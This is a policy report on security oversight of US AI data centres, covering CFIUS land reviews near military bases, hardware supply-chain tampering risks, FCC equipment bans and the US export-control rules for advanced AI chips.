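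President Biden's order of 13 May 2024, published in the Federal Register, gave two related reasons. The land was very close to a strategic missile base, and the site contained specialised foreign-made equipment that could support surveillance and espionage. CFIUS had considered a mitigation agreement but decided that it could not negotiate an effective one that officials could verify.

MineOne immediately lost physical access to the site and remote access to the equipment, except to carry out the order. It had 90 days to remove the equipment and nearly everything it had built, including underground work and utility connections, and 120 days to sell the land. Officials could inspect the site and the company's records, and MineOne had to report its progress weekly.

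MineOne had a sale pending to CleanSpark, an American bitcoin miner. The order did not forbid the sale, but it required MineOne to give CFIUS the buyer's name and wait ten business days for any objection. CFIUS could consider whether the buyer had financial, family or employment ties to MineOne. The deadline for clearing the site fell a month before the deadline for selling it, so a buyer could expect to receive an empty site rather than a working mine. The order did not expressly prevent the next owner from installing similar machines. Part 802 would not ordinarily have applied to an American owner of the same equipment on the same land.

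Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* describes the order as the first presidential prohibition of a real-estate deal and the eighth of any kind to follow a CFIUS referral. With the order, the government also publicly acknowledged for the first time that it had reviewed a specific deal the parties had not filed with CFIUS.

The case is evidence that CFIUS can force a foreign owner out, but much weaker evidence that CFIUS can find one in time. The plot was next to a nuclear base, yet almost two years passed between the purchase and the order, and the investigation depended on a tip. One reason, according to officials at the 2023 forum, is that counties and states keep the records of land sales, and federal staff have limited access to them.

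The same terms would be much harder to meet at a large AI site. If Stargate Abilene were full, its owner would have to remove more than 60 racks a day to clear its 400,000 chips in 90 days, before demolishing any buildings. CFIUS could extend the deadline, but then the equipment it was worried about would stay beside the base longer.

### What distance measures well and badly

A site's distance from a defence installation determines whether CFIUS may review a land deal, but does not by itself determine the outcome. The Pentagon judges risk by combining the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the base and the consequences if something goes wrong. Distance mostly affects the vulnerability.

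Distance is a good measure for some kinds of spying. Aircraft mostly use radio and radar signals that travel in nearly straight lines until the Earth's curve blocks them. On flat ground, an antenna's horizon in miles is about the square root of twice its height in feet, so a receiver on a 50-foot roof has a horizon of about ten miles. It can pick up an aircraft if their two horizons together cover the distance between them. At 12 miles, the receiver could pick up almost any transmitter more than a couple of feet off the ground. At 100 miles, it could pick up an aircraft flying above about 4,000 feet.

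In open air, a signal is also 225 times weaker at 12 miles than at 0.8 miles, because the distance is 15 times as great and strength falls with the square of distance. A powerful radar would still be easy to detect at 12 miles, but the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident probably would not be. Haze, trees and buildings also make cameras less useful as the distance grows.

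The two zones therefore make rough sense, since one mile suits cameras and weak signals and 100 miles suits aircraft in flight. But neither distance is a physical cutoff. At 120 miles, the same receiver on Meridian's plot could pick up an aircraft above about 6,000 feet, yet the land would not be reviewed. A plot on a hill three miles from a base may also have a much better view of it than a plot in a hollow half a mile away. According to GAO, the Air Force has drafted a guide for its staff and for local governments that includes a question about whether a property has a direct line of sight to the base. Line of sight is a better test than distance, although a buyer would find it harder to check in advance.

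Some harms hardly depend on distance. An engineer in another country can tamper with cooling controls over a network, and a tenant can train a forbidden model from anywhere. The chips at Abilene would be just as valuable to a smuggler if Dyess were 500 miles away. A base and a data centre can also rely on the same transmission line without being near each other. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that even concerns about proximity could arise regardless of distance, which makes sense if the concern is who is watching and with what equipment.

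Proximity to a base can also raise false alarms. At the 2023 forum, a representative of Solano County, California, said an unknown buyer had been acquiring land near Travis Air Force Base. Local officials feared a foreign government was behind the purchases. That summer, the buyers turned out to be a group of mostly American technology investors who wanted to build a new city. The county could have resolved years of suspicion quickly if it had known who the beneficial owners were.

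### How the Pentagon chooses the sites

An unlisted base has no zone, so much depends on how the Pentagon decides what to list. GAO's 2018 audit found that the three military departments did not agree on what counted as too close. Two considered every deal individually. The third looked only at buyers from certain countries, and only if the property was within a set distance of places it had designated as critical. That department found no risk in a deal near a training range that all three used. The parties later withdrew the deal because CFIUS planned to recommend that the President block or suspend it.

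Companies did not always give CFIUS detailed locations for all their properties, so reviewers could not tell what was near a base. The Treasury clarified in 2018 that a notice is incomplete without an address or coordinates for every site.

The Pentagon has since put far more staff and money into the work. GAO reports that the office responsible went from 17 positions in October 2017 to 60 in March 2022, though 52 of the 60 were contractors. Its annual funding rose from about $2.4 million to $24.5 million. In December 2021, the Pentagon issued a new instruction that required staff to assess every CFIUS case for proximity risks and referred them to the sites listed in Part 802. That should make the departments more consistent, but it also makes them all more likely to overlook sites missing from the list.

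The government has tended to add sites to the list after discovering a gap in it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has done so after CFIUS found that it could not review a purchase near an important but unlisted installation. Fufeng's purchase in Grand Forks is the clearest example. In March 2023, after that dispute, the Pentagon set up a working group that meets as often as every quarter to discuss the list. GAO counted 242 sites after the September 2023 update, up from 234.

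The much larger expansion of 2024 came from what the Treasury Department's *Definition of Military Installation and the List of Military Installations* calls a comprehensive assessment across all the armed services. The factors included each installation's operations, assets, missions and training. These factors are sensible, but they could justify listing almost any base, and an outsider can't tell from them why one base should have a one-mile radius and another a hundred-mile radius.

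A public list of bases lets an investor check a site before spending money on it, but a hostile buyer can also use the list to choose a site near a base that isn't on it. Changing the list requires a new regulation and usually public comment, so the buyer may have time to complete the purchase first.

Outsiders cannot fully check how well the Pentagon handles the cases it does see. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2024) found that the department had written guides for reducing the risks from foreign-owned land near bases and for monitoring the agreements that followed. It also made five recommendations. The full report is classified, and the inspector general has released no redacted version.

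Finding the deals is still difficult. Foreign buyers of farmland must report to the Agriculture Department, and must report again if they stop using the land for farming. A foreign-owned field that becomes a data centre should therefore appear in the department's records. But GAO found in 2024 that the department collected the information on paper and had counted the largest Chinese holding twice. In autumn 2023 the department compared its records and found 655 foreign landowners who had probably failed to file. It agreed in May 2025 to share certain filings with the Treasury, including those from Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian buyers. GAO reports that, as of July 2026, the department had still not signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

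CFIUS appears to be looking more closely at deals near defence installations. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of land deals near bases, including deals that the parties never filed with CFIUS. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) expects both data centres and land near sensitive installations to receive disproportionate attention. These law firms' accounts of what they see in practice are useful because CFIUS itself says so little, but their clients are probably not typical buyers.

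### State land laws

States have passed their own laws in response to gaps in the federal rule, and several of these laws began with a dispute over one piece of land. North Dakota restricted foreign governments' involvement in farmland and development agreements after the Fufeng dispute. After foreign investors bought a racetrack near a military test range in Utah, the state barred certain foreign entities from owning property and required developers near bases to seek approval.

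In Texas, the dispute was about land for wind turbines near Laughlin Air Force Base. The base commander asked for help, but federal regulators did not object to the project and the state had no power to refuse a permit. A bill to bar buyers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran failed in 2023, but Texas enacted a law against such purchases in 2025.

State laws can ban a purchase outright, while CFIUS has to find a risk in each case. They can also protect bases that the Pentagon has not listed, or set different distances from those in Part 802. Under a 2023 Florida law, certain buyers from China, Russia and five other countries cannot acquire land within ten miles of a military installation, whether or not it is on a federal list. Ten miles is a plausible distance for someone who wants to watch a runway.

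The most serious objection is that such laws punish people for where they come from. Florida's law also restricts most property purchases by people whose permanent home is in China, wherever the land is, and this broader restriction has very little to do with the security of military bases. Chinese residents of the state sued, arguing that the law discriminated by national origin and interfered with federal control over foreign investment. A trial judge refused in 2023 to suspend the law while the case proceeded, and a divided appeals court left it in force in November 2025.

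Nationality is also a poor guide to risk because a buyer's foreign owners can be hard to identify. A clerk who recorded MineOne's purchase might have seen only a Delaware company, and would have had to trace its owners abroad to learn more. CFIUS has intelligence agencies to help it trace owners, while a county office usually has only a form and one or two employees. A state ban that provides no way to identify beneficial owners will mostly stop buyers who disclose their ownership honestly.

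Local officials at the 2023 forum complained that the arrangement forced them to make national-security decisions they had neither the information nor the wish to make. They also wanted the jobs. When Fuyao, a Chinese glass company, announced a $240 million factory in 2014 less than ten miles from the gate of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, the project had almost unanimous support despite quiet concerns about security. Dayton's development agency has since stopped seeking out companies with ties to foreign adversaries, but it will not turn them away.

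Speakers at the forum, including a Pentagon official responsible for projects near bases, suggested a more modest step than a ban: states could add a question to their permit and land-purchase forms about whether CFIUS covers the project, and refer covered projects to the federal government. Applicants could lie or misunderstand the question, but with such a form an official would have seen MineOne's plans before the company installed its machines, and it would have cost the state almost nothing.

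## What is checked inside the site: equipment, suppliers and staff?

Part 802 would not have stopped an American company from running MineOne's machines beside the missile base. Preventing that would require rules about the machines and the people who maintain them. The United States has such rules, but they come from several agencies and mostly govern what companies may sell or what the government may buy. None of them requires officials to routinely inspect the inside of servers in private data centres, so the companies that buy the servers do most of the checking.

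### One server, from design to installation

Nvidia's engineers design the GPUs in an NVL72 server rack, partly with software and ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other companies. Anyone who can edit the design could add circuits that stay idle until they receive a particular signal. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, so a reviewer could easily miss a few hundred extra. An auditor can check the design files and the log of who changed them, but only if Nvidia agrees to share these valuable trade secrets.

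The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then prints the circuits onto silicon. A dishonest manufacturer could alter the masks, the patterned plates that carry the design. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a working processor with a backdoor that needed as little as one extra logic gate and that normal testing was very unlikely to trigger. Nobody has publicly shown such a backdoor in a commercial AI chip. Looking for one is slow and destroys the chip, because a laboratory strips it layer by layer, photographs each layer under an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design.

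Packaging joins the GPU to stacks of memory and mounts them on a base that connects to the circuit board. A saboteur could add a component at this stage or replace one with a doctored version. X-rays can reveal an extra component, but they can't distinguish a doctored one in the expected place from the original.

Contract manufacturers then assemble the boards. Most server boards include a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely even when its main processors are off, so whoever controls it largely controls the server. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on boards from the American company Supermicro, and that some had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has produced such a board in public. An auditor can compare boards with a trusted sample,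 which should expose an added chip but not a change inside an existing one.

Firmware, the low-level software stored in each component, is much easier to alter than silicon, and an attacker can do it after delivery. In 2025 researchers disclosed an accidental flaw in widely used management-controller firmware from the American company AMI that let an attacker skip the login, much as a deliberate backdoor would. The US cybersecurity agency later listed it among flaws that attackers had exploited.

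The last stage at which a server can be tampered with is shipping and installation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, showed that the National Security Agency had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers, fitted it with surveillance implants and sent it on. Numbered seals and shipping records make this harder, though a skilled agency can reseal a box. Attacks at this stage are also easier to target, because someone who intercepts a crate can read the address label, while a factory that alters a chip may not know which customer will receive it.

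### What the usual checks miss

A hardware bill of materials lists a product's components and who made them, and a software bill of materials does the same for code. With good lists, an operator that hears about a flaw like AMI's can find the affected servers in minutes. But the lists contain only what suppliers declare, and a supplier may not know that its distributor substituted a part.

Supplier vetting checks who owns a company, where it works and whether it has been in trouble before. It does little to detect a bribed employee or a network intruder at an honest company.

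A server checks signed firmware in stages as it starts. A small program built into the chip checks the first piece for a digital signature that only the manufacturer should be able to make. If the signature is valid, that piece checks the next one, and so on. The server can also send its operator a signed record of what it loaded. These measures stop an outsider from secretly replacing the firmware, but they don't stop the manufacturer or anyone who breaks into its systems. In an attack discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into software updates from the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Neither vetting the company nor checking its signature would have revealed the malicious code.

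Testing a sample of machines works well for finding problems that affect a whole batch, but it is likely to miss a few altered machines. Abilene's 400,000 chips would fill about 100,000 servers at four to a server. If ten of those servers had been altered, inspectors who picked 1,000 at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding any, even if they recognised every altered server they examined. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to examine about 26,000 servers, which is too many to check with an electron microscope.

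Who tests the equipment also matters. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. The commission had already stopped recognising test labs that foreign adversaries own, control or direct, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026). In October 2026 it went further and voted to block Chinese labs from testing U.S. equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). This removes an obvious conflict of interest. But the tests mainly measure radio emissions, so a trustworthy American lab could still approve a server with a backdoor.

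### Whom the US rules bind

The Commerce Department has the broadest power over equipment. Under rules that the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) finalised that December, it can review deals in information technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. According to LexBlog, this covers importing, installing and using the technology, as well as continuing activity such as software updates. If the department names a new adversary, it can apply the change to transactions already under way. When it issued the first version of the rules in the Federal Register (2021), it gave network management and data storage products, both common in data centres, as examples of what an adversary could exploit.

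In 2024 the department used this power to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, including updates to copies already in use. But data-centre operators do not have to send Commerce a parts list, so officials may never hear about a purchase they might otherwise stop.

Other rules are narrower but more definite.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's technology-supply power | Anyone dealing in the technology under US jurisdiction | Equipment, software and services with links to a foreign adversary, when officials choose to act |
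| Section 889 of the 2019 defence act | Federal agencies and the companies they contract with | Telecom and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act, from 23 December 2027 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Products containing chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT |
| FCC Covered List | Companies that make, import or sell devices needing FCC authorisation | Equipment from named firms, and some foreign-made products whoever makes them |

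Section 889 has barred federal agencies from buying the listed equipment since 2019. Since 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use the equipment as an important part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. A cloud company that guards its buildings with Hikvision cameras could therefore put its federal business at risk.

The chip ban is harder to follow, which helps explain why Congress gave companies five years to prepare. Telecom equipment usually has a brand name on the front, but a memory chip or cheap controller may be inside a power supply inside a server, several suppliers away from the company that signs the contract. The ban does not require agencies to remove chips already in their equipment when it starts.

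Both procurement bans affect AI data centres mainly because the largest cloud companies sell to the government. A developer with no federal customers could install much of the equipment that federal agencies are banned from buying, as long as the FCC has authorised it for sale.

The FCC's Covered List comes closer to a general ban. Listed equipment cannot receive new authorisation, so companies cannot lawfully bring new models to market. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that devices authorised before a listing usually stay on sale. The list once covered mostly named companies, but since December 2025 the FCC has added categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. For most of these products, a device assembled in the United States can still count as "foreign-produced" if domestic parts make up 65 per cent or less of its cost.

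Some of these categories are less relevant to data centres than they sound. The router entry, for example, covers equipment meant mainly for homes, not the large switches that connect racks. The robot entry, however, covers mobile, networked machines over 4.4 pounds that can navigate at least partly by themselves, which would probably include many of the four-legged robots that patrol data centres.

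In July 2026 the FCC also voted to bar devices containing key hardware from listed Chinese firms, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). Until then, the FCC would not approve a new Huawei device but might approve another company's device with Huawei parts inside. Accurate parts lists are now much more valuable, because manufacturers have to know which parts their suppliers use.

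The limits of this approach became clear with optical transceivers, small plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables. An AI data centre needs huge numbers of them to link its racks. In August 2026, *US reportedly expands AI infrastructure security push* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was preparing restrictions on Chinese-made transceivers. The FCC's final rules on equipment authorisation left them out, according to the Korean news report *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025, so American developers could not have replaced them quickly.

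No US rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to set out what equipment an American data centre may contain. As of June 2026, Commerce had not published a draft of its promised data-centre rule. The FCC came close in April, when it asked whether to forbid telecom carriers to connect with data centres that listed firms own or operate. Under the FCC's usual definition, a listed firm's affiliates can include companies in which it holds a stake of about 10 per cent, so such a ban could affect data centres that are not obviously Chinese-owned. In November an interim rule addressed data centres directly, but through export controls. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the rule is meant to stop restricted customers from using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's licence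 requirements, none of which concerns equipment such as inverters or cameras in American data centres.

The April proposal rests on firmer evidence than most. The FCC had earlier found that China Telecom's American network misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months, and that some of it belonged to the US government. The misrouting did happen, but it does not prove spying because misrouting can be accidental. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026) reports that China Unicom's US subsidiary said a ban would "fundamentally fracture a critical segment of the global communications network". An American telecom trade group also objected. China Unicom has an obvious interest in opposing a ban, but a ban would impose real costs on companies that do business in both countries.

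### Batteries, inverters and transformers

An AI data centre also depends on its power equipment. Large transformers reduce the voltage of grid power. Batteries keep the servers running when that power fails, and inverters turn the batteries' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Much of this equipment connects to a network so that its maker can monitor and update it. An attacker who got in through that connection could learn when the site is busy, or cut its power.

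The best-known case at a defence installation involves batteries from the Chinese manufacturer CATL, which the utility Duke Energy had installed at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Duke disconnected them in December 2023 after members of Congress raised concerns, and said two months later that it would remove them. CATL said the batteries had no communication link through which it could control them, and Duke said they were not connected to the base's network. Nobody has published evidence of tampering. Congress has also barred the Pentagon from buying batteries made by CATL and five other Chinese companies, starting in October 2027, but the ban does not apply to a private data centre next to the base.

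In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar inverters they took apart, and others, including cellular radios, in some batteries. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall between the equipment and the internet. But the report relied on two anonymous sources, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. It also did not show that anyone had used the devices in an attack. Someone may have hidden them deliberately, or a manufacturer may have used the same circuit board in several products and never updated the manual.

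There is better evidence that a supplier can switch equipment off. In November 2024, during a commercial dispute between the American supplier Sol-Ark and the Chinese manufacturer Deye, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. Many inverters accept commands over the internet as a normal feature, so disabling them did not require a secret radio. A reviewer could have found the problem by asking who could send commands to the inverters, but not by searching for undocumented parts.

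Transformers have fewer electronics, but modern ones can have remote sensors and controls. In 2019 US officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer, meant for a substation in Colorado, to Sandia National Laboratories for examination. They did not publish the laboratory's findings, so other utilities with similar transformers could not learn whether they had a problem.

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-made inverters to the Covered List, regardless of the manufacturer's nationality. Its notice quotes a government finding that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" or use them to collect data. The finding is plausible after the Deye dispute, but the passages in the notice describe vulnerabilities rather than an attack.

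The FCC narrowed the entry less than a month later by revising its definition in a second notice (FCC, 2026). *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) explains that the entry now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can sometimes send power back to it. It also covers wired connections such as Ethernet as well as wireless ones, and inverters designed to accept a communication part later. Manufacturers can still ask the Defense Department for an exemption.

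If an AI data centre has a battery plant that sells power to the grid, new foreign-made inverters for that plant would normally come under the ban. The inverters in an ordinary backup system, which supply only the building, probably would not. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, which is the aim stated in the underlying finding, but it does less for a data centre whose own backup power could be made to fail on command during an outage. FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez supports protecting networks from foreign adversaries but said that companies found the recent changes to the list "haphazard and chaotic".

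### The engineers in China

Microsoft used engineers in China to work on Pentagon cloud systems, an arrangement that did not depend on foreign equipment. According to a ProPublica investigation in July 2025, an engineer in China explained what had to be done, and an American escort with a security clearance copied the engineer's commands into the government system. Some escorts earned little more than the minimum wage. The systems held sensitive material below the classified level, including data that supported military operations.

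Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, and it stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the report. The report did not show that an engineer stole or damaged anything, although an escort who could not understand the commands could not have been relied on to notice.

A better arrangement would have a second, equally skilled engineer approve each command before it runs, and keep a log that the first engineer cannot edit. That means paying two skilled people to do one person's work. Supervising contractors in the machine room also takes technical skill. A guard can escort a contractor to the chillers and watch everything they do, but may not be able to tell a firmware update from an attack.

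American rules on staff are patchy for private sites. The Pentagon can set conditions for its own cloud suppliers, and Congress has now done so. For other companies, Morgan Lewis points to Justice Department rules that restrict countries of concern from accessing bulk personal data and government-related data. Those rules can affect a data centre's relationships with vendors. Because they cover access to data, they would probably not apply to a maintenance contractor who can turn off the cooling but never touches such data.

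### China has the same worries

China treats American chips much as the United States treats Chinese equipment. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale in China under US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature, but it did not publish an example of a compromised chip.

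Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer added in August that kill switches would give hackers a weakness to exploit. That is a reasonable argument against building a kill switch into a chip, but it doesn't prove that none exists. China can do little to check a closed design with billions of transistors, and American proposals to make chips report their location give it another reason to be suspicious.

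In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. In one respect this is tougher than the FCC's approach, which generally leaves authorised equipment in place.

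Chinese commentators describe the American component ban as political and protectionist. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026) quotes experts who say the ban does not rest on evidence of a security problem. They are partly right about the evidence, but China's own chip rule also protects domestic manufacturers, and the Chinese regulator's public case against the H20 was no stronger than the FCC's case against inverters.

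One possible solution is a security device that neither government has to take on trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls all data going in and out. Anyone could inspect the second processor's design. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The device could also prove claims about how the owner used the chip, or roughly where it was, without revealing the owner's data.

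Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure, and they say all sides would have to monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and processors. Inspectors would therefore still have to check hardware, though they could concentrate on one small, public design instead of every chip in the server. Software updates would be another concern, because under the proposal a chip could stop working if its owner did not install one every three months or so. That is the kind of control that worried the Chinese regulator, and it would be acceptable only if both sides had a say in the updates.

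### Security levels for a whole site

An operator can pass every check on its suppliers and still have careless staff or a poorly secured network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, therefore grades security by the kind of attacker an AI developer could probably keep away from its model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one attack |
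|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | A few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

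Tampering with chips at a factory belongs near the bottom of the table because few attackers other than states could do it. Stolen passwords and unpatched management controllers are a danger at almost every level, so a developer with limited money should usually secure its passwords and patch its controllers before buying an electron microscope to inspect chips.

The levels concern theft of model weights, so they are an incomplete test for a site near a defence installation. A data centre could protect its weights and still have a roof antenna pointed at the runway, or backup batteries that someone else can turn off. The levels are also voluntary. In January 2025 the United States announced a framework for exporting AI chips and models that would have required extensive security measures at some data centres abroad from 2026, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not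 enforce the framework.

RAND's recommendations for the highest security levels include a physical limit on how fast data can leave the site, which works even if inspectors have missed a backdoor. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries one megabit per second, a thief needs about three months to send out a copy. At one gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours. A site that only trains models could perhaps accept the slower connection, but many large campuses are also meant to answer questions from millions of customers, which requires a faster one.

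## What do export controls demand of a site that houses advanced chips?

The United States has mostly used export controls when it has tried to make data-centre security compulsory, and these barely affect a site like Stargate Abilene. Moving chips within the country is not an export, so the owner needs no licence to install 400,000 of them in Texas. To put the same chips in Abu Dhabi, the owner would need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and BIS could attach conditions to it. American rules about customers and records can therefore be stricter for a data centre in the Gulf than for one next to an American bomber base.

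### How a chip comes under control

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by arithmetic. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast and gets the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. BIS ignores that figure.)

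A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Without this measure, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below the TPP limit, and sell them as a set. The small chips would still have a high density, because each would have a smaller area as well as a lower TPP.

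BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the thresholds for data-centre chips. A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Category | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second tier | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
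| Second tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's score is more than three times the first limit. A manufacturer can also design a chip to fall just below such limits. Nvidia's H20, which later worried the Chinese regulator, scores 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. The US government required a licence for it anyway in April 2025.

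A seller may need a licence to export a chip over the threshold, depending on the destination and the buyer, and BIS may grant or refuse it. For years BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for the most powerful chips to China. In January 2026 it switched to deciding case by case for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples (BIS, 2026). The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the limit was evidently set with that chip in mind.

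For these sales to China, BIS requires testing before export and caps the volume at 50 per cent of what the manufacturer sells to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Approval therefore depends partly on how the buyer runs its data centre, even though American inspectors have little freedom to inspect sites in China.

### Approving the site instead of the shipment

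An ordinary export licence covers particular goods sent to a particular recipient. But a large data centre takes deliveries for years, and much of the risk comes from what happens between deliveries. On 2 October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres. An operator would apply once, and if the government approved, suppliers could ship chips to it without a separate licence for each order.

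In return, the operator had to let American officials inspect the site and had to account for its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that pre-approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Its records for other buyers show how many chips suppliers have shipped over the years, but not how many are still on site.

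Three months later the Biden administration built a worldwide system around this scheme. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. All other countries, including the Gulf states, India and Malaysia, were subject to a cap. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its allocation, and would then refuse them.

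The default cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Stargate Abilene alone now has about 20 times that capacity, though the cap seemed large in January 2025.

A company could avoid its host country's cap by qualifying for one of two kinds of pre-approval under the rule. National approval gave a company its own allocation in one country, separate from the country's. Universal approval was open to companies from the allied group and covered sites in many countries. BIS let a company with universal approval put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside that group, and required 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries. BIS also said that the chips' owner should apply. At a site like Abilene that would be Oracle, which would have needed contracts binding Crusoe to the security rules.

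Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, and the baseline security obligations for approved sites from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). On 13 May 2025, before either date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Kharon, BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

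BIS then took 18 months to publish the replacement it had promised. The old text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and lawyers were unsure which parts still applied. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office issued a formal determination on the non-enforcement announcement (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May BIS clarified that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, under a 2023 requirement that the pause did not affect (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

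### Renting what you cannot buy

That guidance dealt with Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad but did little about those that rented them. In January 2009 BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity over a network did not come under export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was sound for its time, because export law covers goods, software and technology that go to someone, and a customer who sends a calculation to a distant computer receives only the answer.

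The valuable part of AI computing can be its output. A Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy a single H100 could rent thousands of them in a third country, train a model and download the weights. The chips would never move, so officials carrying out an end-use check (a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are in the declared place and put to the declared use) would find them in the right racks. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence, depending on what the supplier knew about dangerous uses such as weapons.

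In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to close this gap, by what Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, called an overwhelming majority. In June, Morgan Lewis still listed expanded authority over remote access among the pending proposals. Other proposals would raise the civil penalty from just under $375,000 per violation to $1.2 million or four times the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case. The extra time would help with data centres, where a forbidden tenant may be discovered only years after the chips arrive.

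### The rule since 19 November 2026

The administration issued BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term. The rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including the caps and the controls on model weights.

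Under the main new provision, a supplier needs a licence to ship controlled chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Knowledge includes having reason to know this or being aware that it is highly probable. BIS will decide applications case by case.

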